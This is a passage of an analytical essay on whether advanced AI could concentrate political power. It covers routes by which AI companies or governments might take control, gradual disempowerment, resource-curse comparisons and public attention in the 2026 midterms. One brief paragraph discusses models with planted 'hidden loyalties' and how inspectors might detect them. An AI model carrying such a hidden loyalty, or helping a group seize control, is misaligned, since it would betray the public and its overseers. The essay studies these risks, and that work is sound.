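nonplus describes the ranges as wide and says they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. No past event resembles this one closely enough to provide a frequency. The post comes from the same organisation as the study of AI-enabled coups, so it isn't independent support for that study. The comparison between routes is probably more useful than the total, because other people can check the reason behind it, which is that a company that wants to take over has to get past its own government.

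The total also isn't an estimate of the risk to democracy. The public could lose control of major decisions in a country that still held elections, even if thousands of people shared power and no group of 25 controlled the future. That seems easier to reach than the outcome nonplus considers, so it could be more likely.

### Can governments stop the companies?

Events in June support the lower estimate for company leaders. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the Commerce Department's order and said that the government should block unsafe models only through a transparent and fair legal process, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It still switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same evening. Anthropic had the world's best hacking model, but it either could not or did not want to use it against an order it considered a mistake.

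Complying caused fairly little disruption, however, because the models had been on sale for only a few days and customers could go back to older ones or switch to a rival's. If hospitals, banks and the army had needed Mythos 5 every hour, switching it off would have hurt the government at least as much as the company. Cotra's argument concerns this second situation, and the June order provides little evidence about it.

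The order is also evidence that the more dangerous routes on nonplus's list are plausible. Officials stopped a leading AI company in one evening, and a head of government who wanted a company's help could threaten it with the same power. Rival companies wouldn't be much protection, because they would all face the same government.

Cotra notes that close competition also gives companies less time to make sure their AI is safe. Keeping several companies at the same level could therefore reduce the danger from a single company but increase the danger from AI that nobody controls.

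### The "normal technology" objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better AI brings power as quickly as these arguments assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. A very intelligent AI without access to money, machines or official authority could do little.

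*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into three stages. A review in Jotwell illustrates them with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and notes that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. A company could therefore be far ahead in invention while the army and the courts hardly changed.

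There is a strong objection to the idea that a lead of a few months could be turned into control of a country. Armies take years to buy equipment and train people to use it. Replacing soldiers with robots would require factories to build them, and AI can't substitute for factories that don't exist. By the time an army had changed, rivals would probably have caught up with the model that made the change possible.

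Slow adoption of AI protects least against people who already run powerful organisations. A president needs AI to spread only through the security services, rather than the whole economy, and an AI company needs it only in its own offices, where the use of agents has been growing much faster than in most workplaces. The speed of adoption also depends on choices. Lawyers and regulators slow it in peacetime, but an army that feared losing a war might skip most of their checks.

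A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to reach farms, but it didn't help design better versions of itself, as AI might. The argument that change will be gradual is stronger as a claim about timing than about where society will end up. If power shifts over 30 years instead of three, courts, parliaments and voters have more chances to respond, but no guarantee that they will.

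### What would change the odds

Evidence of how well AI persuades people outside paid surveys would be among the easiest to collect. A lead in AI would matter more than the experiments so far suggest if campaigns with the best models won over clearly more voters than equally well-run campaigns with open-weight models, and less if most people ignored political chatbots.

Cotra's argument would gain support if AI's abilities began doubling in weeks rather than months while rivals stayed as many months behind, or if companies began keeping their best models to themselves for long periods. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if models kept improving quickly but government departments, armies and large firms went on working much as before. Both could happen at once, with a huge lead inside one company and little change outside it. The question would then be whether that company could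 use its lead before the government noticed.

The most useful facts for judging whether someone could misuse the armed forces or police through AI are how many people must agree before a unit can act, and who can change the instructions its AI follows. An army that used far more AI but kept human crews and bought from several suppliers would be harder to misuse than one with less AI and a single person in charge of it. If a government could switch AI suppliers within days, that would also be good evidence that it didn't depend on the leading supplier, especially if it had tried switching with systems it used every day.

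Hidden loyalties are the hardest to judge. If inspectors found one in a model that a government had already used, that would be strong evidence that the danger is real. A search that found none would be only weak evidence against it, unless the same inspectors had shown that they could detect loyalties planted by other researchers.

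## Would governments still answer to citizens whose work they no longer need?

Automation could take away citizens' leverage over their governments even if everyone had equally good AI. How serious this would be depends on why governments answer to citizens.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) explains democracy as the outcome of a bargain. At first, a rich elite holds all the power, but the poor can threaten a revolution, especially during a recession, when they have less to lose. The elite could promise them money, but the poor know that the threat usually passes and that the elite will then have no reason to keep paying, so the promise may not be enough to calm them. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they can elect a government that keeps paying.

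An elite that can crush a revolt with little harm to itself has no need to grant democracy. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Robinson and Acemoglu (2005) therefore expect elites to create democracy when repression would harm them too much and citizens don't believe their promises of future concessions.

Some history fits the theory. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out. The timing suggests that their rulers feared revolution but doesn't prove it, because the ideas that inspired the revolutionaries could also have persuaded some of the reformers.

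### What a strike is worth

AI could weaken workers' bargaining power by making strikes less costly to rulers. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year and its rulers keep 30% of whatever it produces. Workers demand a concession that would cost the rulers 12 units. If the rulers refuse, a strike will stop 60 units of production and cost them 30% of that, or 18 units, so they concede. Once AI takes over much of the work, the same strike will stop only 20 units of production. Refusing will then cost the rulers 6 units, which is less than the concession, so they will refuse.

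If *s* is the rulers' share of output, *L* is the output that a strike would stop and *c* is the cost of the concession, the rulers concede when

s × L > c

With these numbers, the workers must be able to stop more than 40 units. Below that level they still have some bargaining power, since the rulers would give up as many as 6 units to avoid a strike that stopped 20. Automation would reduce what workers can win long before it left them with nothing.

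The rulers may also be able to end the strike by force. If using force lost them 10 units, they would choose it over a concession of 12, even if that concession would avoid a loss of 18. AI could therefore weaken workers both by replacing them and by making them easier to police.

A strike like this could win higher wages, but probably not the vote. If the rulers lost 12 units a year under democracy, they would lose 120 over a decade, far more than the 18 from one strike. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson focus on revolution, in which an elite could lose everything it has.

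The bargain can also fail. Democracy redistributes money, which gives the elite a motive for a coup, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect very unequal societies to have more trouble keeping democracy. Ordinary people have sometimes helped defeat a coup by refusing to work. When right-wing officers and politicians seized Berlin in March 1920, a general strike helped bring them down within days. If machines had been running the railways, power stations and ministries, the strike would have mattered much less.

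### Taxes and armies

Citizens can also put pressure on a government by hiding their income or refusing to pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that even collecting taxes depends on widespread voluntary cooperation. A government that got its money from a few automated companies would need much less cooperation.

Budgets could show whether this is happening. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens when AI replaces most workers, Drago and Laine (2025) suggest watching whether other governments begin to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil. A rise in the share from corporate taxes could mislead, though, since most companies' profits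 still depend on their employees, and a government might raise corporate taxes because voters asked it to.

The need for soldiers has given ordinary people leverage too. Drago and Laine take an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as infantry armies replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. Kulveit and colleagues take a modern example from the sociologist Charles Tilly, in which states had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed motivated soldiers and educated workers.

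But needing soldiers doesn't make a state democratic. The Soviet Union had a huge conscript army and gave its conscripts no say in who governed them. Mass armies make it riskier to ignore the population, but a government can reduce that risk with propaganda, secret police and harsh punishment for deserters.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine give two reasons why governments and large companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money through their work and taxes, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do nearly all work would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people.

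They use schools as an example. Teaching jobs might not be safe even if parents preferred human teachers however good AI became. Governments fund schools partly because educated workers produce more and pay more tax. Without that return, a government that cared only about revenue would have little reason to pay the teachers. A government that parents could vote out would still have a reason, so the example is more convincing for a dictatorship than for a democracy.

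Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a long-term reason to develop other industries. Oil states also still need people to run the government and the army. AI would keep improving, and it could also do those jobs.

In a broader argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and culture serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and none of them can function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work. If AI replaced that work, people would also be less able to steer deliberately. People without wages have little to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.

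Competition would drive this change. A company that kept its human managers could lose customers to one that didn't, and a state that kept human officials could fall behind its rivals. Life might even improve for a while. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, but where citizens have less and less influence over the government.

The two accounts differ most over who ends up with power. Drago and Laine mostly expect the people who own or control AI to keep power over everyone else, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose it too, leaving nobody really in charge, because competition would push them to hand over decisions to systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise.

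This difference affects which remedies would work. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and give each person AI that acts on their behalf, which would help against a small group of owners. But people could still lose control of the overall result if every citizen, company and ministry had obedient AI and competition forced them to delegate more to it. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems obedient isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

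Both accounts assume that AI will be able to replace people in almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But progress might stop before AI can do every job, or voters might interrupt it. If repairs, nursing and building work still required people, a strike by those workers could stop much of a largely automated economy.

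### What oil can teach us about AI

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that can pay their bills without most of their citizens' work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule. The paper found at least limited evidence for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for stronger security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy.

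Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged findings that link oil to dictatorship. A country may have both oil and a dictator for some older reason, such as its colonial history. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006 and methods that remove the effect of permanent differences between them. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

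*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income democratized at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratized at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference was fivefold when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person were counted as oil producers.

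They also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo had used the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries. Most of these countries had become more democratic over time, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a resource curse. But countries without oil had moved further toward democracy, so oil could still have held the others back.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and the money began to reach rulers directly. This explanation fits the timing well, but other things changed around 1980, and the statistics can't rule all of them out.

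The explanation suggests that AI will present governments with a dilemma. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will still need their citizens' taxes, but the companies will become extremely rich. If governments tax those profits heavily, they can support people who have lost their jobs, but they will depend less on those people for revenue. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The tax would have to come with strong democratic control, because the revenue alone could make a government less dependent on its voters.

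*Position* also exaggerates when it says most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

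Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. If they are right, Oman's rulers built a welfare state out of fear rather than kindness, and rulers with AI police might not need to buy peace. Oman also shows that a government can look after its people well without giving them the power to remove it.

Oil hasn't had the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. A possible reason, according to the bargaining theory, is that if oil can pay for schools and pensions, democracy costs the rich less in taxes, so they have less reason to oppose it. AI revenue might likewise weaken opposition from landowners and factory owners, but not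 from the owners of AI, who would pay the tax.

Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it had an efficient bureaucracy, little corruption and active news media long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Venezuela shows that this pattern doesn't always hold. It had held competitive elections for about forty years before governments funded by oil money dismantled its democracy.

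Norway shows that a good democracy can manage a huge source of income fairly, but even there the state still needs its people. About 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff the army, the police and the ministries. Norway's example therefore doesn't show that democracy would survive if most citizens had no economic role.

### Citizens who already have the vote

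Most of the oil research is about why dictatorships fail to become democracies, but citizens of existing democracies already have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, makes this point against gradual disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and could use it to redistribute the gains from automation to those who lose their jobs.

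People can have political power without working. Most pensioners no longer have jobs, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, and parties compete for their votes. A majority of voters without jobs could have even more influence in elections. But today's pensioners live in societies where other people's work still matters, and where anyone who tried to ignore an election would need help from human police, judges and civil servants.

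Rich democracies also have a strong record of survival. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied the years 1950 to 1990 and found little evidence that growing richer turned dictatorships into democracies. But wealth made existing democracies much more likely to survive, and none fell above the income threshold mentioned earlier. If AI makes countries richer, this pattern would seem to be good news.

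Whether wealth from AI would protect democracy depends on why wealth has protected it before. If the reason is that comfortable people have too much to lose from violent conflict, AI could make democracy safer, as long as enough of the new wealth reaches ordinary people. But rich countries between 1950 and 1990 also relied on educated workers, whom a dictator would have found hard to replace. If that reliance protected their democracies, AI could raise average income while removing the protection. We can't tell from Przeworski and Limongi's data which explanation is right, because no country in the data had become rich by replacing its workers.

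More recent history is less reassuring. Drago and Laine note that 2024 was the 19th consecutive year of decline in global freedom. Hungary was far richer than most countries where democracy had collapsed, yet after 2010 Viktor Orbán's government changed the constitution and electoral rules, while its allies gained control of much of the media. In 2022 the European Parliament called Hungary an "electoral autocracy". All this happened while the government still needed Hungarians to work, pay taxes and staff its offices.

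Economic leverage therefore doesn't protect democracy automatically. People have to notice what is happening, agree that it is worth resisting and act together, which is difficult when a government moves one step at a time. Elections can still stop such a government. In 2023, Polish voters removed a governing party that had spent eight years extending its control over the courts and public broadcasting.

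The intelligence curse is most dangerous for people who live under dictatorships, since they have no vote to protect them when their work loses its value. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for breaking the curse. Citizens of strong democracies have time to vote for protections, such as a share of the income from AI, while their work still gives them leverage. If they wait until their work no longer matters, a government that wanted to weaken elections would have less to fear from strikes, tax resistance or disobedient officials.

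### Are workers already losing ground?

American workers receive an unusually small share of the country's income. In the non-farm business sector, labour's share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was as high as 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). A broader measure, which covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% in the third quarter. 2026 is on track to be the first year that measure is below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

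Workers can earn more even as their share of income falls. If an economy grew from 100 to 150 while labour's share fell from 60% to 50%, workers' income would rise from 60 to 75. Owners' income would rise faster, from 40 to 75.

Today's AI can't have caused most of the decline in labour's share, because the decline began too early. The share fell sharply between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, was fairly stable for a decade after the Great Recession and has been falling again since the pandemic, according to *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), a study from the Boston Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. The study finds that technology explains some of the latest decline, but technology includes much more than AI. In a September headline, Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) described the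 record low as coming before the AI boom had even begun.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he saw signs of AI replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He thought the effect on inequality would depend partly on whether AI companies kept competing.

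Phillips's article presents labour's falling share of income as a sign that workers' bargaining position has worsened. This is plausible for pay, but the share is a poor measure of political leverage. The people who operate a country's power grid earn a tiny part of its income, but everyone would notice within minutes if they all stopped work. A million well-paid office workers would have much less leverage if AI could take over their jobs in a week. To apply the strike example to a real country, economists would need to know how much production a strike would stop and how quickly employers could replace the strikers, and labour's share measures neither.

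Labor's share of income is still worth watching because a shift of income from workers to owners can increase inequality. The Boston Fed notes that this can happen because households own capital much less equally than they earn wages. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, greater inequality makes democracy harder to sustain.

### Elections that decide little

Dependence on AI could produce the hollowed-out democracy described earlier. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. The politicians would still make the final decisions, but they might have no independent way to judge the advice.

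Suppose a ministry buys an AI system to handle welfare claims and dismisses 5,000 clerks. Ten years later, a newly elected minister wants to change the rules. The supplier estimates that the change will take two years and cost a lot. Nobody left in the ministry understands the system well enough to check that estimate, and the clerks who could have processed the claims by hand have found other jobs or retired. Even if the supplier is honest, the minister can't do what voters elected them to do.

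Lawmakers would have similar trouble supervising the ministry. A parliamentary committee that can closely examine 100 new rules a year would check one in ten if ministries issued 1,000, but one in a hundred if AI helped them issue 10,000. The committee could use AI to read the rest, but a system from the ministry's own supplier might miss the same problems the ministry's system does. Human officials can also explain their decisions under questioning, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that an AI system's reasons could be too complex for people to review.

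Relying on a few companies for tax revenue could also limit voters' choices. If two AI companies each supplied 20% of a government's revenue and one moved a quarter of its taxable profits abroad, the government would lose 5% of its revenue. A party that wanted to regulate the companies would have to tell voters which services it would cut if that happened. No ordinary taxpayer in a country with 20 million of them can make a threat like this. Oil companies have less of this power because they can't move an oil field, but an AI company might be able to run its models in another country's data centres.

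Governments already rely on contractors, lawmakers often know less than the agencies they oversee, and large employers threaten to leave when they dislike a law. AI would make these problems worse if it left governments with fewer suppliers to choose from and fewer people who understood the government's systems. How much influence voters would lose therefore depends on how much they had before.

### How far did policy follow voters before AI?

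The best-known attempt to measure this influence in the US is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 article by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 that pollsters had asked the public about. For each one, they compared the views of middle-income people, people near the top tenth of incomes, and major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

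When Gilens and Page controlled for what richer Americans and interest groups wanted, they found that middle-income Americans had almost no influence on policy. The government adopted about 18% of proposed policy changes when only a fifth of richer Americans supported them, and about 45% when four fifths did.

Critics objected that the two income groups usually wanted the same things, which makes it difficult to tell whose wishes the government followed. Omar Bashir tested the method and found that it could miss substantial influence by ordinary citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the same set of proposals. On those, the richer group got its way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%.

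This criticism weakens the claim that America was an oligarchy, but it doesn't show that ordinary voters were in control. The government may have given them much of what they wanted only because richer people wanted it too. The figures also don't measure the kind of influence that matters most here. Someone just inside the top tenth of incomes might be a doctor or an engineer, and neither Gilens and Page nor their critics separately measured what billionaires or the heads of the largest companies wanted.

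AI could make disagreements between the rich and ordinary voters more common. Employers now have practical reasons to want good schools, healthy workers and reliable trains, as do their employees. An employer that replaced its employees with AI would care less about all three and more about cheap electricity and low taxes on data centres. Ordinary voters would then have to win more often against the wishes of the rich, and the 185 disputed proposals offer only limited evidence that they could.

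## Would the public pay attention to how the most powerful AI is governed?

Ordinary voters can win a disagreement with the owners of AI only if they notice it and care enough to act. The last part of premise 6 is that citizens could stop paying attention to who controls the best AI, even while they can still vote.

Opinion polls alone can't answer this question, because people's opinions about AI don't show its salience, the weight they give it compared with other issues. Someone may think AI is developing too fast but choose a candidate because of food prices. People's concerns about AI may also have little to do with how it is governed. A family angry about its electricity bill may have no view on who should control the best models. Even a strong, widespread concern has little effect on an election if both candidates share it.

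### Why attention might fade

People who are content with cheap AI may feel they have no stake in rules for the most powerful kind. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to defend interests that all their members share. Suppose a new rule lets three AI companies overcharge 100 million households by $20 a year. Campaigning against the rule would take a household more than $20 worth of time, and the household would benefit from a repeal even if it did nothing. Each company would gain about $667 million a year, so it could easily pay lobbyists to defend the rule. A gradual loss of public control would be even harder to organise against, because people would not see a charge for it.

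In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters weren't interested, because politicians and journalists relied on the managers' expertise. This advantage shrank when a subject became prominent. Rules on how to test a frontier model are at least as technical as takeover law. The dispute over Fable 5 in June was quiet in Culpepper's sense, since officials and Anthropic settled it in 18 days without a vote in Congress. However, Anthropic didn't have the rule it wanted at the start.

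### Why attention might move to the frontier

If cheap AI becomes as ordinary as electricity, people may stop arguing about it and start arguing about the powerful systems that only a few actors have. Accidents could speed up this shift. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined focusing events, which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about oil spill laws for more than a decade, and it passed one 17 months after the spill.

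Christopher Wlezien, one of the critics of Gilens and Page, compares the public to a thermostat. In his model,

R = P* − P

where *P** is the amount of regulation people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is how much more they would like. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, people who want 6 and have 2 would like 4 more. If the government raises regulation to 5, *R* falls to 1, although people want as much regulation as before. If AI then becomes more dangerous and they want 8, *R* rises to 3.

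The public can adjust its demand for AI regulation to match current policy only if it can tell how strong that policy is. Most people would hear about a new AI law without reading it, so a weak law could reduce the demand for regulation almost as much as a strong one.

### An issue that rises and falls

Attention could also rise and then fade. The economist Anthony Downs described such a cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would require, lose interest and turn to a newer problem. Downs expected this to happen when a problem hurts only a minority and many people benefit from the arrangements that cause it. AI could easily fit that description if most users are satisfied.

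Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes governments set up when public attention peaks often keep working after the public loses interest. The US created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and the agency has survived many years in which few voters named pollution as their main concern. A short period of public attention to frontier AI might therefore be enough if it produced strong institutions.

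| Theory | What to measure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Who organises and pays for campaigns | People and companies with a lot at stake, and few ordinary users |
| Culpepper | How closely new rules match companies' wishes | Closely when news coverage is low, less closely when it is high |
| Birkland | News coverage and hearings after an accident | A sharp rise, especially if people can see the harm |
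| Wlezien | Share of people who want more regulation | A fall after the government adds rules, a rise after it removes them |
| Downs | Share of people who name AI as the top problem | A quick rise, then a fall even if the problem remains |

### What Americans think about AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the US, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too quick.

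Surveys from earlier years suggest that much of this wariness appeared in the first year of ChatGPT and then stopped growing. In Pew surveys of more than 5,000 American adults each, the share who said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The share who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Models improved a lot between 2023 and 2025, so better AI doesn't automatically make people more worried.

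Support for regulation is very broad, though the wording of the questions probably helps, since few people will tell an interviewer that they are against safety. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI faster with fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn and found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never to be developed or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

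These answers reveal little about what people think of concentrated power. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. But the question about human control doesn't specify which humans. A dictator's surveillance system and a frontier model that obeyed only one company's chief executive would both be under human control.

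### How much weight voters give it

Few voters rank AI above every other issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects polls from just before the November midterm elections, and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) adds one from NBC News. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports exit polls that give a very different impression.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
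|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% picked AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% picked AI data centres |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres affected your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

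A voter can call several issues major but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll also asked about AI directly, while respondents to the New York Times/Siena poll had to think of it themselves. So AI mattered somewhat to a majority of voters but was the top issue for almost none. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 22% named the economy as the most important issue, and AI tied for 19th.

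These small numbers are still a big change. Reason points out that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, AI ranked above education. The change matches the early part of Downs's cycle, but it would also match a lasting rise in attention. We won't be able to tell which it is until later elections.

A small group of committed voters can decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters choose a candidate based only on AI, and 70% of them support the one who is tougher on it. If they would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate gains 1.2 points over the opponent. If only 0.5% of voters chose this way, the gain would be 0.2 points. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

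### Jobs, electricity bills and chatbots

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and the time children spend with chatbots.

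Electricity bills gave candidates a more local way to campaign on AI. Schneier recalls in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that much of the 2025 debate set humans against machines, with each better model threatening the jobs of writers, teachers or programmers. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governor's race that year after linking high bills to data centres and arguing that the centres should "pay their fair share". GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested that other Democrats could copy her.

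Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). The Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line policies on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). On the Republican side, a group backed by President Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres.

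### What the campaign money bought

Much of the money for AI campaigns came through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending by super PACs focused on AI, with $27.9 million from groups close to the industry and $44.4 million from groups that want tighter control of AI. The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million.

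Leading the Future lost the only competitive general-election race it entered, a Senate race in South Carolina, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). The defeated senator, Darline Graham, had received $4.5 million from AI donors. Her opponent's ads called her "Data Center Darline" (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most other Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. By late October, the industry's groups were already changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against AI, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

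Gage reports that the groups on the other side, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat 11 candidates between them, and that all 11 lost. Guardrails Alliance chose targets from both parties in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

Such win records can mislead, because a group can back candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

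The same caution applies to the 11 defeated candidates. If each had a 90% chance of losing without the ads, all 11 would still lose about 31% of the time. The chance would be higher in a year when one national swing decided many races at once.

The side that wanted tighter control outspent the industry, so the industry's losses don't show that money is useless in politics. AI companies could also afford far larger campaigns. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, almost 600 times what the industry's super PACs spent.

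### How far AI decided votes

Voters made their clearest decisions about AI in local ballot measures. Cities and counties held 41 votes on data centres, most of them on bans, pauses or stricter planning rules. The industry lost 40 of them by Gage's count and 39 by Reason's. Olson's theory of collective action explains this well. A data centre's neighbours bear much of the harm it causes, and they are few enough to organise. Badly governed frontier AI would harm everyone, and a group that large is much harder to organise.

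The effect on congressional races is much harder to measure. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. President Trump and his party were unpopular on many issues. Reason calls the midterms a data centre election but agrees that no single issue explains so large a victory.

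Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats were "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. This count leaves out the Republicans who won. If the winners were boosters just as often, being a booster would not explain who lost.

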